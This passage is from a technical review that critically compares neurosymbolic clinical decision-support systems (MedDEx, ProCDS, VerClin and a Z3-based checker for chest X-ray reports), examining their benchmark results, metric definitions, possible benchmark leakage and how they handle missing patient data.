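The 13-point gain on MEGA-CDP is large, but the test favours MedDEx because Lu and colleagues compiled its rules from the same trees that produced the patients and the correct answers. Every method had access to the same guideline knowledge, but MedDEx's executor is bound to reach the reference conclusion when given the right facts. The result therefore shows that a small model often fails to follow a decision tree correctly, even when the patient description is clear enough. It can't show that the tree represents the guideline correctly, because any mistake by GPT-5.2 would be in both the rules and the answers. Chen and colleagues checked the material from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths. The 96.29% agreement figure is an average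 of graded scores from a judge model, not the percentage of conclusions that were right.

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat the same model alone by less than one point. Lu and colleagues explain that several options often remain after the rules have run, so the model still has to choose. The questions may also be partly responsible. Language models wrote them, and in an example that Li and colleagues print, the description already mentions the treatment that is the correct answer. MedDEx reached this accuracy in 1.1 seconds per case, far faster than MedAgents, a discussion among copies of the model that took 152.3 seconds. However, asking the model once took 0.9 seconds and was almost as accurate.

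The third benchmark, LungCURE, is the most informative because its patients are real. *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 lung cancer cases collected in China, with records in Chinese and English. Lu and colleagues say the treating clinicians wrote the reference plans, but Hao and colleagues report that senior clinicians wrote them for the benchmark, strictly following the NCCN and Chinese guidelines. A high score therefore means that a plan agrees with the guidelines, though not necessarily with what the patient's own doctor did.

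| LungCURE measure, with Qwen3-8B | Model alone | LCAgent | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stage, Chinese | 2.3% | 22.1% | 30.3% |
| Exact stage, English | 3.4% | 18.3% | 31.9% |
| Plan agreement with the correct stage supplied, Chinese | 54.5 | **65.6** | 60.9 |
| Plan agreement with the correct stage supplied, English | 51.7 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Plan agreement from the record alone, Chinese | 53.4 | **57.4** | 53.9 |
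| Plan agreement from the record alone, English | 49.6 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| Drug precision from the record alone, Chinese | 47.5% | 45.1% | 63.5% |
| Drug precision from the record alone, English | 53.4% | 57.1% | 65.2% |

LCAgent scored higher on plan agreement in Chinese, with and without the correct stage. On the Chinese records, MedDEx's plans were only half a point better than those the model wrote unaided, although a larger share of the drugs it named were in the reference plan. With the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, MedDEx led on every LungCURE measure.

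LCAgent combines a language model with rules, so its two wins are not evidence for using a model without them. The system, which Hao and colleagues also built, uses separate model calls to assign T, N and M, then ordinary code to combine them into an overall stage and pick the treatment scenario. MedDEx relies more on rules, since its code also assigns T, N and M.

### Why most of the stages were wrong

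With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx got the exact stage in only about 30% of cases, even though rules calculated it. The model often gave those rules incorrect evidence. A stage counts as exact only if T, N and M are all correct.

Lu and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, T was right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%. If the mistakes were independent, all three would be right in about 25% of cases (0.52 × 0.71 × 0.67). The actual figure was 27%. Misread records are the most likely explanation for most of the errors, but the published figures don't separate the causes. Some errors may come from the reference stages or from the calculator, which has to classify unclear findings, such as a vaguely described spot that may or may not count as spread.

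The calculator was still a clear improvement over having the same model assign the categories itself, which got T right in 27% of cases, N in 36%, M in 44% and all three in 8%. Extracting a measurement is evidently easier for a small model than applying the staging rules to it.

A further comparison is less reassuring. A judge model scored the explanations for the stages out of 100. Lu and colleagues kept the calculator's stages, almost three-quarters of which were wrong, and changed the source of the explanations. The model's own explanations scored 46.5, and those built from the rules scored 70.8.

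### What the rules contribute to the plan

With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, removing the stage calculator lowered exact staging by 18.8 points but plan agreement by only 1.3 points. Lung cancer has more than 100 combinations of T, N and M, and the router sorts them into nine scenarios, so many staging errors still leave the patient in the correct scenario.

Selecting the guideline text mattered much more. Plan agreement fell by 12.7 points when Lu and colleagues gave the model the text for all nine scenarios instead of the selected one, and by 3.2 points when the model, rather than the rules, selected the scenario. Much of MedDEx's advantage therefore comes from showing the model a single relevant passage, and a good retrieval system might provide a fair part of that advantage without a rule executor.

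The router depends heavily on the form of its input. It chose the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases when given structured facts and a calculated stage, but in 24.7% when the same rules were applied to a free-text patient profile and a stage assigned by the model.

Lu and colleagues compared rules directly with a language model by giving both the same patient facts and the correct stage. The rules chose the reference scenario in 79.9% of cases. The model chose it in 38.3% when given a list of scenarios and in 59.5% when also given the entry rules word for word. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered the result to 35.4%. Most of the gap was in metastatic disease, where the rules reached 86.8% and the best prompt 52.1%. This is the paper's strongest evidence for letting code choose the pathway, because misread facts can't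 explain the difference. However, the reference scenarios are imperfect because a keyword program extracted them from the clinicians' plans.

Nine scenarios are also a coarse summary of a guideline. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) describes a machine-built tree with 3,302 nodes for the NCCN guideline on the most common type of lung cancer. In MedDEx, the rules choose the patient's scenario, and the model still picks the drugs from the text for that scenario. When Lu and colleagues matched drug names by program, an average of 65.2% of the drugs in the plans MedDEx made from the record alone were in the reference plan. Some of the others may be reasonable alternatives. The scores measure agreement and don't distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones, so they don't give a catch rate or a rate of unsafe plans.

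### What stronger models might change

Frontier models wrote the rules, but Lu and colleagues tested the system only with small models. A frontier model would probably extract facts better, which would make MedDEx more accurate. It would probably also follow written rules better, which would reduce the benefit of an executor. The size of each effect is unknown.

Results for larger models on the same benchmarks make it less likely that only small models depart from the guideline. Chen and colleagues gave the models the guideline text and found that GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 63.1% of MEGA-CDP cases, barely more than the 60.9% for Qwen3-8B, which runs on a single graphics card. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it in 75.4%. These percentages are not comparable with Lu and colleagues' agreement scores, and newer models may do much better.

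Larger models read lung cancer records far better than smaller ones. In Hao and colleagues' tests on a sample of LungCURE cases, Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times the size of Qwen3-8B, got the exact stage right in 61.5% of the Chinese cases when working from images of the records. Adding LCAgent raised this to 66.3%, and raised the model's drug precision from the record alone from 31.6% to 62.0%. Hao and colleagues call LCAgent's gains consistent, but their English results are mixed. Across three large models, plan agreement in English fell in 10 of 12 comparisons when LCAgent was added, in one case from 33.5 to 14.4. Running Lu and colleagues' routing test on a frontier model, with the same facts given to the model and the rules, would show much more clearly whether rules still help larger models.

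### ProCDS and sleep apnoea

MedDEx's rules are fixed in advance, but ProCDS has a language model write rules for each patient and revise them if they don't lead to a conclusion. *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which assesses obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. ProCDS uses Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and an engine searches for a way to derive a goal from them.

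The algorithm has five steps:

1. The model reads the medical guideline and the patient's record and extracts a first set of rules and facts.
2. It reads both again, together with its first attempt, and adds whatever it missed.
3. It translates the rules and facts into Prolog.
4. The Prolog engine tries to derive the diagnosis.
5. If the engine returns an error or no definite result, the model revises the rules and facts and the engine runs again.

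The fifth step can repeat, although Tan and colleagues say that one revision already helps considerably. A reviewer for MICCAI, the conference that published the paper, asked for results with and without the second round of extraction. Tan and colleagues replied with an explanation of the round's purpose but did not give the comparison. The Prolog engine always gives the same result for the same code, but the model generates that code with some randomness, so two runs on one patient may use different rules.

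Tan and colleagues tested ProCDS on 1,797 patients from the Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai. They drew up 14 rules from the literature, had experts validate them, and classified a patient as high-risk if three or more applied. ProCDS classified 99.5% of patients correctly with either GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The figure was 85.2% for GPT-3.5 alone and 92.2% for BERT, an older language model trained for the task.

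The 99.5% measures agreement with a reference class that came from counting rules. It isn't diagnostic accuracy, because doctors normally diagnose sleep apnoea by recording the patient's breathing overnight. ProCDS was nearly perfect at finding the relevant facts and counting up to three rules, and a short conventional program could do the same if the facts were already in coded fields. Its accuracy in detecting sleep apnoea depends on how good the 14 rules are, which the experiment didn't test.

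### Revising the rules until one fires

The riskiest part of ProCDS is the revision step, which treats the lack of a conclusion as a fault to fix. Suppose a man clearly meets two of the 14 rules, and a third depends on his weight, which nobody recorded. The right answer is "unknown" until someone weighs him. In the formula that Tan and colleagues give for this step, the language model receives its earlier rules, facts and code, but not the record or the guideline. It could assume a weight, loosen a rule or count the third rule as unmet. Any of these would produce a definite answer, with a Prolog derivation that looks as orderly as a sound one.

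Revision is less risky when the code itself is at fault, because repairing it needn't change any medical fact. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues report in *The Interpreter as Teacher* that language models often write bad Prolog, for instance by inventing built-in commands. But faulty code can't explain most of the failures when data are missing. With complete records, ProCDS using Llama 3 produced only 8 errors before revision, compared with 205 when Tan and colleagues hid two pieces of information from each of a randomly chosen tenth of the patients.

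Their figures allow a rough test of whether revision leads to wrong answers. Assuming revision changed only the cases with errors, the number of errors it cleared can be compared with the increase in correct answers, calculated from the rise in accuracy. The last two rows cover GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Tan and colleagues also used.

| Test | Model | Errors before revision | Errors after | Errors cleared | Additional correct answers |
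|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea, random facts hidden | Llama 3 | 205 | 78 | 127 | about 118 |
| Sleep apnoea, random facts hidden | GPT-3.5 | 172 | 91 | 81 | about 81 |
| Sleep apnoea, key facts hidden | Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 45 | about 43 |
| Sleep apnoea, key facts hidden | GPT-3.5 | 45 | 12 | 33 | about 33 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 | 57 | 18 | 39 | about 25 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 32 | 23 | 9 | about 6 |

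Nearly all the cleared errors became correct answers for sleep apnoea, but about a third became wrong answers on the mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a sleep apnoea patient is either high-risk or low-risk, so even a guess has a good chance of being right, whereas a guess at a number is almost always wrong. We can't tell from the sleep apnoea figures how often the model recovered a fact from context and how often it guessed correctly. A guess among nine treatment scenarios or dozens of drugs is more likely to be wrong than a guess between two risk levels, so the same loop could do more harm there.

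Revision also does not correct wrong answers that the engine reaches without an error. With GPT-3.5 and random facts hidden, about 267 patients were still in the wrong class after revision, and remaining errors account for only 91 of them. The other 176 or so had a definite, wrong answer that did not trigger revision. The total is puzzling, because hiding facts about a tenth of the patients should affect only about 180 of them, and ProCDS made just 8 mistakes with complete records.

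A safer version of the loop would let the model repair its code freely but accept a new fact only if the model cited the passage in the record that supports it. If a decisive fact were still missing, the loop would return "unknown" and name the measurement the doctor needs to take.

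## VerClin and guideline matching when evidence is incomplete

ProCDS revises its rules until they produce a diagnosis. VerClin, which Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, can instead record that the evidence doesn't settle a question. It uses logical rules to determine which guidelines apply to a conversation about a patient, then gives these to a language model, GPT-5.2, which writes the answer. Unlike MedDEx's rules, VerClin's don't choose the treatment pathway.

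Fan and colleagues explain the system with an invented patient. A 52-year-old man has had chest tightness on and off for four days. It comes mostly on exertion, such as climbing stairs, and goes away when he rests. He is slightly short of breath but has had no nausea, sweating or fainting. His vital signs are stable, his heart tracing (ECG) shows non-specific changes, and a first blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, is normal. He has also just taken a 13-hour flight, and his left calf is a little sore. He asks whether he can go home if his tests look okay.

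Two dangerous conditions fit parts of this story. Tightness on exertion may mean that the heart isn't getting enough blood. A long flight, a sore calf and breathlessness may mean a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot forms in a leg vein and travels to the lungs. Fan and colleagues illustrate the design with invented answers rather than output from their experiments. In their example, GPT-5.2 on its own concentrates on the reassuring tests and suggests that discharge may be reasonable, while VerClin advises against discharge until doctors have investigated both conditions.

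### Triggers, exclusions and claims

A language model first turns each guideline in VerClin's catalogue into a structured entry with triggers and hard exclusions. A trigger is a condition under which the guideline applies, and it can be strong, moderate or weak. A hard exclusion is a condition that rules the guideline out. Each entry also has a priority (critical, high, medium or low) based on how risky it would be to leave the guidance out. A guideline can have a critical priority even if the patient's findings point to it only weakly.

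Each trigger or exclusion becomes a small logical program built from ALL, ANY and NOT. VerClin rewrites the program as a list of alternatives, each a set of propositions that must all hold:

*c* = (*p*₁₁ AND *p*₁₂ AND …) OR (*p*₂₁ AND *p*₂₂ AND …) OR …

Suppose a guideline on pulmonary embolism applies to anyone who is short of breath after a long journey and has either calf pain or leg swelling. The program then has two alternatives, one with calf pain and one with swelling. Most propositions have fixed fields for the person, the finding, the time, and any number and unit. VerClin leaves guideline wording that doesn't fit these fields unchanged, because a rough translation could make the rule too broad.

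A language model also extracts the facts. It breaks the conversation into claims, each with a subject, a time, a status such as present or denied, and the exact words that support it. Every claim also belongs to a particular patient and question. If the man mentions that his sister once had a clot in her lung, that claim can't help satisfy a trigger about him.

### Why "unknown" must differ from "false"

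The reasoner, an ordinary program, compares the propositions with the claims and gives each proposition one of four values. A proposition is "entailed" if the claims support it, "contradicted" if they support its opposite, "both" if they support the proposition and its opposite, and "unknown" if they support neither. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with four such values in the 1970s so that a computer that had stored contradictory information could still answer questions sensibly.

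NOT swaps "entailed" and "contradicted" and leaves the other two values unchanged. The table gives VerClin's results for AND and OR when two propositions have different values.

| One proposition | The other | Joined by AND | Joined by OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Entailed |
| Entailed | Unknown | Unknown | Entailed |
| Entailed | Both | Both | Entailed |
| Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
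| Contradicted | Both | Contradicted | Both |
| Both | Unknown | Both | Both |

The last row departs from Belnap's logic, in which "both" AND "unknown" is false. VerClin's version keeps a conflict in the notes visible. Clinical Quality Language, the rule language that HL7 maintains, has only true, false and null, so it can represent a missing fact but has no separate value for a contradictory one.

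The man's record doesn't mention leg swelling, perhaps because nobody has looked. His sore calf satisfies the trigger above anyway. But if the trigger required swelling, a program that treats missing findings as false would drop the embolism guideline, just as if a doctor had examined the leg and found no swelling. VerClin would instead mark the trigger "unknown" and leave open whether the guideline applies. The normal troponin doesn't count against the embolism guideline either, because it doesn't contradict the trigger's conditions about flights or calves.

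A missing fact could also change the man's HEART score, which emergency doctors often use to grade chest pain. The score gives up to two points each for the history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, and 4 to 6 is moderate. If a doctor judges his history moderately suspicious, the man gets one point each for history, ECG and age, and none for troponin. That makes three, but the record doesn't mention smoking, diabetes or any other risk factor, and just one would move him from low to moderate risk.

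In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured how often this mistake happens, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators, including HEART. A program that treated missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk group, compared with 0.1% for a program that treated missing findings as unknown and asked a simulated clinician about any that could change the result. By design, half the cases lacked findings needed to determine the risk group, so the error may be rarer in practice. But in real published case reports, the text contained enough information to determine the HEART category only 13% of the time.

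Language models often guess when patient information is missing. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether patients met the threshold on a clinical score. GPT-5.2, the model that writes VerClin's answers, was right in 93% of cases with complete information. When the result depended on the missing facts, it correctly answered "unable to determine" in only 11% of cases, or 57% when told to reason step by step. Across all the models, 82% of the errors in step-by-step answers came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact.

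Newer systems still have this problem. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 systems investigate questions about real hospital records. Every system was more likely to give a definite verdict when the record couldn't support one than to withhold a verdict when it could. The benchmark separates "lack of data" from "medically ambiguous", much as VerClin separates "unknown" from "both". A test may be enough to supply a missing result, but conflicting evidence may need a doctor's judgement.

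### From matched guidelines to an answer

A guideline matches at the strength of its strongest entailed trigger. An entailed exclusion rules the guideline out, however strong the trigger. An exclusion with the value "both" leaves the guideline unresolved, while an "unknown" exclusion leaves the match in place.

That last choice suits guidelines that recommend checking for a dangerous condition, since an unneeded scan usually does less harm than a missed clot. It is riskier for guidelines that recommend a drug. For example, a metformin guideline with a hard exclusion for eGFR below 30 would still match a patient whose eGFR nobody has measured. A safer design would let each guideline specify how to handle an exclusion when the patient's data is missing.

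When an unknown proposition could change whether a guideline matches, VerClin sends it to a language model, a step that Fan and colleagues call semantic closure. Propositions in strong triggers go first, then those in weaker ones. The model might have to judge, for instance, whether "mild soreness in his left calf" counts as a symptom of a clot in a leg vein. It must choose one of the four values and cite evidence from the conversation. If the answer fails a check of its citation and format, VerClin resets the value to "unknown". The reasoner then runs again with the accepted judgements, and the cycle repeats until no useful questions remain or it reaches a set limit. Even with these checks, the model can cite a real sentence and misjudge what it implies.

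Semantic closure can interpret words in the conversation, but it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded. Fan and colleagues describe a process in which guidelines that are still unresolved don't go on to the next stage. If the embolism trigger depended on leg swelling and nobody had recorded whether the leg was swollen, GPT-5.2 would receive neither the guideline nor a prompt from VerClin to have the leg examined. In this respect, VerClin could treat an unknown fact much like a false one. Vera Zúñiga's program requests the missing fact instead, and it needed only about half as many questions as a program that requested every missing input.

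VerClin sends the matched guidelines to several copies of a language model, each playing a medical specialist. Each copy labels a guideline applicable, partially applicable or not applicable to the patient and writes a short recommendation. VerClin keeps the guideline if at least one specialist assigned to it labels it applicable or partially applicable.

It then orders the accepted guidelines by *d* = 1 + ρ + σ, where ρ runs from 0 for critical priority to 3 for low priority, and σ runs from 0 for a strong trigger to 2 for a weak one. Guidelines with lower values of *d* come earlier and get more emphasis.

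| Priority | Strong trigger | Moderate trigger | Weak trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Low | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the embolism guideline is critical but only a weak trigger matches, its value is 3. It then comes before low-priority advice that fits the man perfectly, ties with medium-priority advice that has a strong trigger, and comes after high-priority advice that has a strong trigger. Fan and colleagues also write that higher-priority guidance comes earlier regardless of trigger strength, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Sorting by priority first and using trigger strength only to break ties would guarantee it.

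Finally, GPT-5.2 receives the specialists' recommendations and, separately, the original sentences of each accepted guideline, with the triggers and evidence that matched. Its instructions require it to include the accepted guidance, but no program checks whether it does.

### Scores against plain retrieval

Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on three benchmarks. OpenAI produced HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 difficult health conversations, and HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with clinicians. For both, physicians wrote marking criteria worth different numbers of points, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. The Professional score is adjusted for length because the length of an answer can influence automated marking (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the third, *LLMEval-Med*, from health records and expert-designed scenarios.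 Fan and colleagues used 211 of its questions, on medical reasoning and on safety and ethics, and counted an answer as usable if it scored at least 4 out of 5.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med, usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default reasoning | 37.64 | 41.17 | 79.62% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31% |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52% |
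| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52% |

The retrieval system is the most useful comparison because it gives GPT-5.2 five passages from the same catalogue that VerClin uses. VerClin beat the retrieval system by between four and five points on each HealthBench set. On HealthBench Professional, however, retrieval alone scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning.

One likely reason is that the catalogue came from the benchmarks' own material, including HealthBench's marking criteria. Fan and colleagues say they excluded the test set to avoid leaking answers. But when they analyse the specialists, they distinguish "case-authored" guidance from guidance that came from other cases, which suggests that some guidance was written for the case under test. The specialists rejected 13.0% to 20.1% of the guidance from other cases, depending on the benchmark, and at most 1.1% of the case-authored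 guidance. Overall, they kept about nine-tenths of the matches. No clinician checked these decisions, so the figures don't establish that the specialists removed the right guidelines.

On HealthBench Professional, plain retrieval from Fan and colleagues' catalogue beat OpenAI's product ChatGPT for Clinicians by almost 11 points. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) lists OpenAI's results as 59.0 for that product, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. Comparisons between papers are rough, since Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their own system scored five or six points higher when given the whole conversation instead of the last message. Still, so large a lead is probably due more to the catalogue's resemblance to the marking criteria than to better medical reasoning.

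Fan and colleagues also studied VerClin's failures on the target benchmarks, corrected its rules and medical definitions, and froze the corrections before the final scoring. They acknowledge that the results therefore measure performance fitted to these benchmarks. They then removed parts of the system one at a time and retested it on HealthBench Professional, using two slightly different full versions for comparison.

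| Part removed | Full version | Without the part | Points lost (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guideline sentences in the final step | 74.38 | 68.70 | 5.68 (3.02 to 8.41) |
| Corrections from past failures | 74.20 | 69.45 | 4.76 (2.19 to 7.52) |
| Semantic closure | 74.20 | 65.56 | 8.65 (5.13 to 12.27) |

Without the corrections, VerClin scored slightly below plain retrieval (69.89), so its lead depends on corrections fitted to this benchmark. It scored even lower without semantic closure, because many guidelines remained unresolved. VerClin therefore relies heavily on a language model's judgement to connect patients' words to the rules. Fan and colleagues did not test it without hard exclusions or risk ordering, so their experiments can't show whether either safety feature helped.

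The average also doesn't show that, before the length adjustment, VerClin trailed retrieval on both typical and difficult good-faith questions and made its largest gains on adversarial ones. On HealthBench Hard, its biggest advantage was in completeness, and it was worse at following instructions. That score isn't adjusted for length, so longer answers could explain part of the gain. The run also used an earlier configuration, because the later one would have needed roughly 36,000 more model judgements, or about 36 per conversation. Each system answered each benchmark only once.

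Grading flaws probably don't explain VerClin's lead over retrieval. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split criteria that bundled several requirements and regraded the same HealthBench Professional answers. Six models' overall scores fell by up to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

### Better answers and dangerous ones

A higher HealthBench score doesn't necessarily mean fewer dangerous answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning points for some criteria can make up for missing others. An answer to the man with chest tightness could earn points for explaining his test results clearly and arranging a follow-up appointment without mentioning a clot. Fan and colleagues define a failure as a case in which VerClin scores below retrieval, and no clinician reviewed the failures for harm, so their results don't include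 a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. VerClin also can't block an answer. If GPT-5.2 read the embolism guideline and still told the man to go home, VerClin would deliver that answer.

The safety and ethics section of LLMEval-Med, which includes questions on drug safety and prohibited medical practices, is the closest the experiments come to measuring safety. VerClin gave usable answers to 103 of the 109 questions in this section, and retrieval to 101. Retrieval was ahead by two on the 102 reasoning questions, so the systems tied overall. A difference of two answers is too small to favour either system, because the ten physicians who checked a sample of the benchmark for Zhang and colleagues judged 86% of the items factually correct.

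## Testing chest X-ray diagnoses with a logic solver

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an output check for X-ray reports drafted by vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Each draft has a Findings section, which describes what is visible, and an Impression, which names the diagnoses. Unlike VerClin, the check tests each diagnosis in the finished draft and can delete the ones that fail.

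The two sections can disagree. For example, a model may describe a blunted costophrenic angle but never mention pleural effusion. The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner at the outer bottom edge of each lung, where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A pleural effusion is a collection of fluid around the lung. When the patient is standing, the fluid sinks into that corner and rounds it off. A model may also diagnose pneumonia without describing anything in the lungs that would suggest it.

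### How Z3 tests a diagnosis

GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians audited and corrected them. Each dataset has its own rule base. The check of a draft then has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, goes through a fixed list of possible findings and marks each one true or false. A finding is true only if the Findings section explicitly affirms it.
2. A string-matching program lists the diagnoses in the Impression.
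3. For each diagnosis that the rule base covers, the solver Z3 receives the findings, the rules and the statement that the patient does not have the diagnosis. It works out whether all of these can be true together.

Z3 tests whether Φ ∧ *K* ∧ ¬*d* is satisfiable, meaning whether the findings (Φ) and the rule base (*K*) can be true while the diagnosis (*d*) is false. If so, a patient could have these findings without the diagnosis, so the findings don't establish it. If not, the findings and rules entail the diagnosis, meaning it must be true whenever they are.

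Suppose the only rule is that a blunted costophrenic angle means there is a pleural effusion. (Singh and colleagues use this finding and diagnosis as an example, but the paper doesn't include its rules.) If a draft describes a blunted left angle, Z3 finds that "the angle is blunted", "a blunted angle means effusion" and "there is no effusion" can't all be true. If the draft describes a sharp angle instead, the rule doesn't apply, and "no effusion" is consistent with everything else. The rest of the verdict depends on whether the Impression lists effusion.

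| Findings | Effusion in the Impression? | Can the findings, the rule and "no effusion" all be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle blunted | Yes | No | Supported |
| Angle blunted | No | No | Missed |
| Angle sharp | Yes | Yes | Unsupported |
| Angle sharp | No | Yes | Correctly excluded |

Singh and colleagues also call unsupported diagnoses "hallucinated", which is too strong for some of them. They apply the term both to diagnoses that contradict the findings and to those the findings leave open. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a similar checker from Amazon that tests chatbots' answers about company policies. It distinguishes the two cases, labeling an answer "invalid" if the rules contradict it and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false. A radiologist would also treat them differently, perhaps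 deleting a contradicted diagnosis but ordering another scan for one that is still possible.

Amazon's checker also has an "impossible" verdict for premises that contradict the rules. Singh and colleagues don't describe an equivalent, although their rule bases can include statements that one diagnosis excludes another. Suppose that under one rule, clear lungs and a normal heart mean a normal chest, and under another, a normal chest excludes effusion. A draft that describes clear lungs, a normal heart and a blunted angle then contradicts the rules. Z3 can't find a consistent case with or without a given diagnosis, so it would mark every diagnosis in the Impression as supported, including an unrelated one such as a broken rib. The builders could prevent this by first using Z3 to check whether the findings and rules are consistent by themselves.

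### Soundness and completeness

Singh and colleagues define soundness, *S*, as the share of diagnoses in the Impression that the findings entail. Completeness, *C*, is the share of entailed diagnoses that appear in the Impression. If *E* is the set of entailed diagnoses and *D* the set in the Impression, then

*S* = |*E* ∩ *D*| / |*D*| and *C* = |*E* ∩ *D*| / |*E*|.

For example, if the findings entail effusion and an enlarged heart, and the Impression lists effusion and pneumonia, both scores are one half.

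The study tested seven models on five collections of chest X-rays. Three collections (MIMIC-CXR, Indiana and CheXpert-Plus) pair images with radiologists' reports, and two (CheXpert and NIH-CXR14) come with diagnostic labels. The results below are averages across datasets and use the solver's verdicts as the standard, so they measure whether each Impression agrees with the model's own findings.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Reported soundness | Reported completeness |
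|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.785 | 0.711 | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.676 | 0.543 | 0.965 | 0.939 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.618 | 0.429 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.534 | 0.359 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 0.532 | 0.241 | 0.970 | 0.893 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 0.475 | 0.200 | 0.956 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.944 | 0.428 | 0.994 | 0.874 |

The reported soundness can't come from the printed definition, under which soundness would equal precision (the share of stated diagnoses that have support) and completeness would equal recall. All seven rows instead fit a formula that An and colleagues use, in which soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, and completeness is 1 minus the share that are missed diagnoses. A decision is one possible diagnosis for one report. Most possible diagnoses are neither stated nor entailed, so even a poor model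 gets most decisions right. For example, Llava-Vicuna-7B has a soundness of 0.956, although more than half of the diagnoses it stated had no support in its own findings.

An and colleagues' formula measures how often a question gets a wrong approval, which is useful to a company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions a day. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. But a radiologist looking at a diagnosis wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is precision.

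Singh and colleagues also adopt An and colleagues' soundness target of 0.99, which only Qwen3-VL-8B reaches. They call this model a "conservative observer" because it rarely states an unsupported diagnosis but omits 57% of the diagnoses that its findings entail (a recall of 0.428).

### What the filter deleted

On the two labelled datasets, Singh and colleagues used the solver to delete every unsupported diagnosis from the Impression. For MedGemma-27B on CheXpert, this raised soundness from 0.930 to 0.960 and precision by 0.002, but lowered recall by 0.060. For the same model on NIH-CXR14, it raised soundness from 0.951 to 0.978 and precision by 0.178, but lowered recall by 0.033.

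By the printed definition, soundness after filtering should be exactly 1, because only entailed diagnoses remain. The paper doesn't explain why its figures are lower, but all 14 comparisons (seven models on two datasets) closely fit An and colleagues' formula when the datasets' labels are used as the standard. A diagnosis then counts as wrong if it doesn't match the label, even if the findings entail it. If this interpretation is right, the published figures are enough to roughly reconstruct what happened to MedGemma-27B's diagnoses.

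| Per 10,000 decisions | CheXpert, before | CheXpert, after | NIH-CXR14, before | NIH-CXR14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses stated | 699 | 401 | 495 | 220 |
| Correct diagnoses stated | 295 | 171 | 330 | 302 |
| Diagnoses missed | 1,769 | 1,893 | 512 | 540 |
| Stated diagnoses that are correct | 30% | 30% | 40% | 58% |

On CheXpert, the filter deleted 43% of the wrong diagnoses and 42% of the correct ones, so it was hardly better than deleting diagnoses at random. It was useful on NIH-CXR14, where it deleted 56% of the wrong diagnoses and only about 8% of the correct ones. The datasets differ in both their labels and their rule bases, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Precision rose for every model on both datasets, but by only 0.002 for Llava-Vicuna-7B on NIH-CXR14.

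Singh and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small and clinically advantageous, since fewer false diagnoses mean fewer unnecessary procedures. But a fall of six points is large for a model whose recall started at about 14%. The soundness score does not reflect this loss, because a model that left every Impression blank would have a soundness of 1 by An and colleagues' formula. On NIH-CXR14, that model would also have a completeness of about 0.92, close to the 0.927 that Llava-Vicuna-7B reached after filtering.

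Some of the diagnoses counted as wrong may be right, because the labels are imperfect. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a program that reads the original radiology reports and labels 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. If the radiologist didn't mention a finding, the program can't label it as present. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read CheXpert images, and the original reports had omitted findings that at least one of them considered definitely or probably present. The omission rate reached 43.8% for an enlarged heart. Counting a finding as present when only one radiologist thought it probable is a generous standard, but the omissions still make the precision figures above uncertain and probably too low.

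### False findings that support a wrong diagnosis

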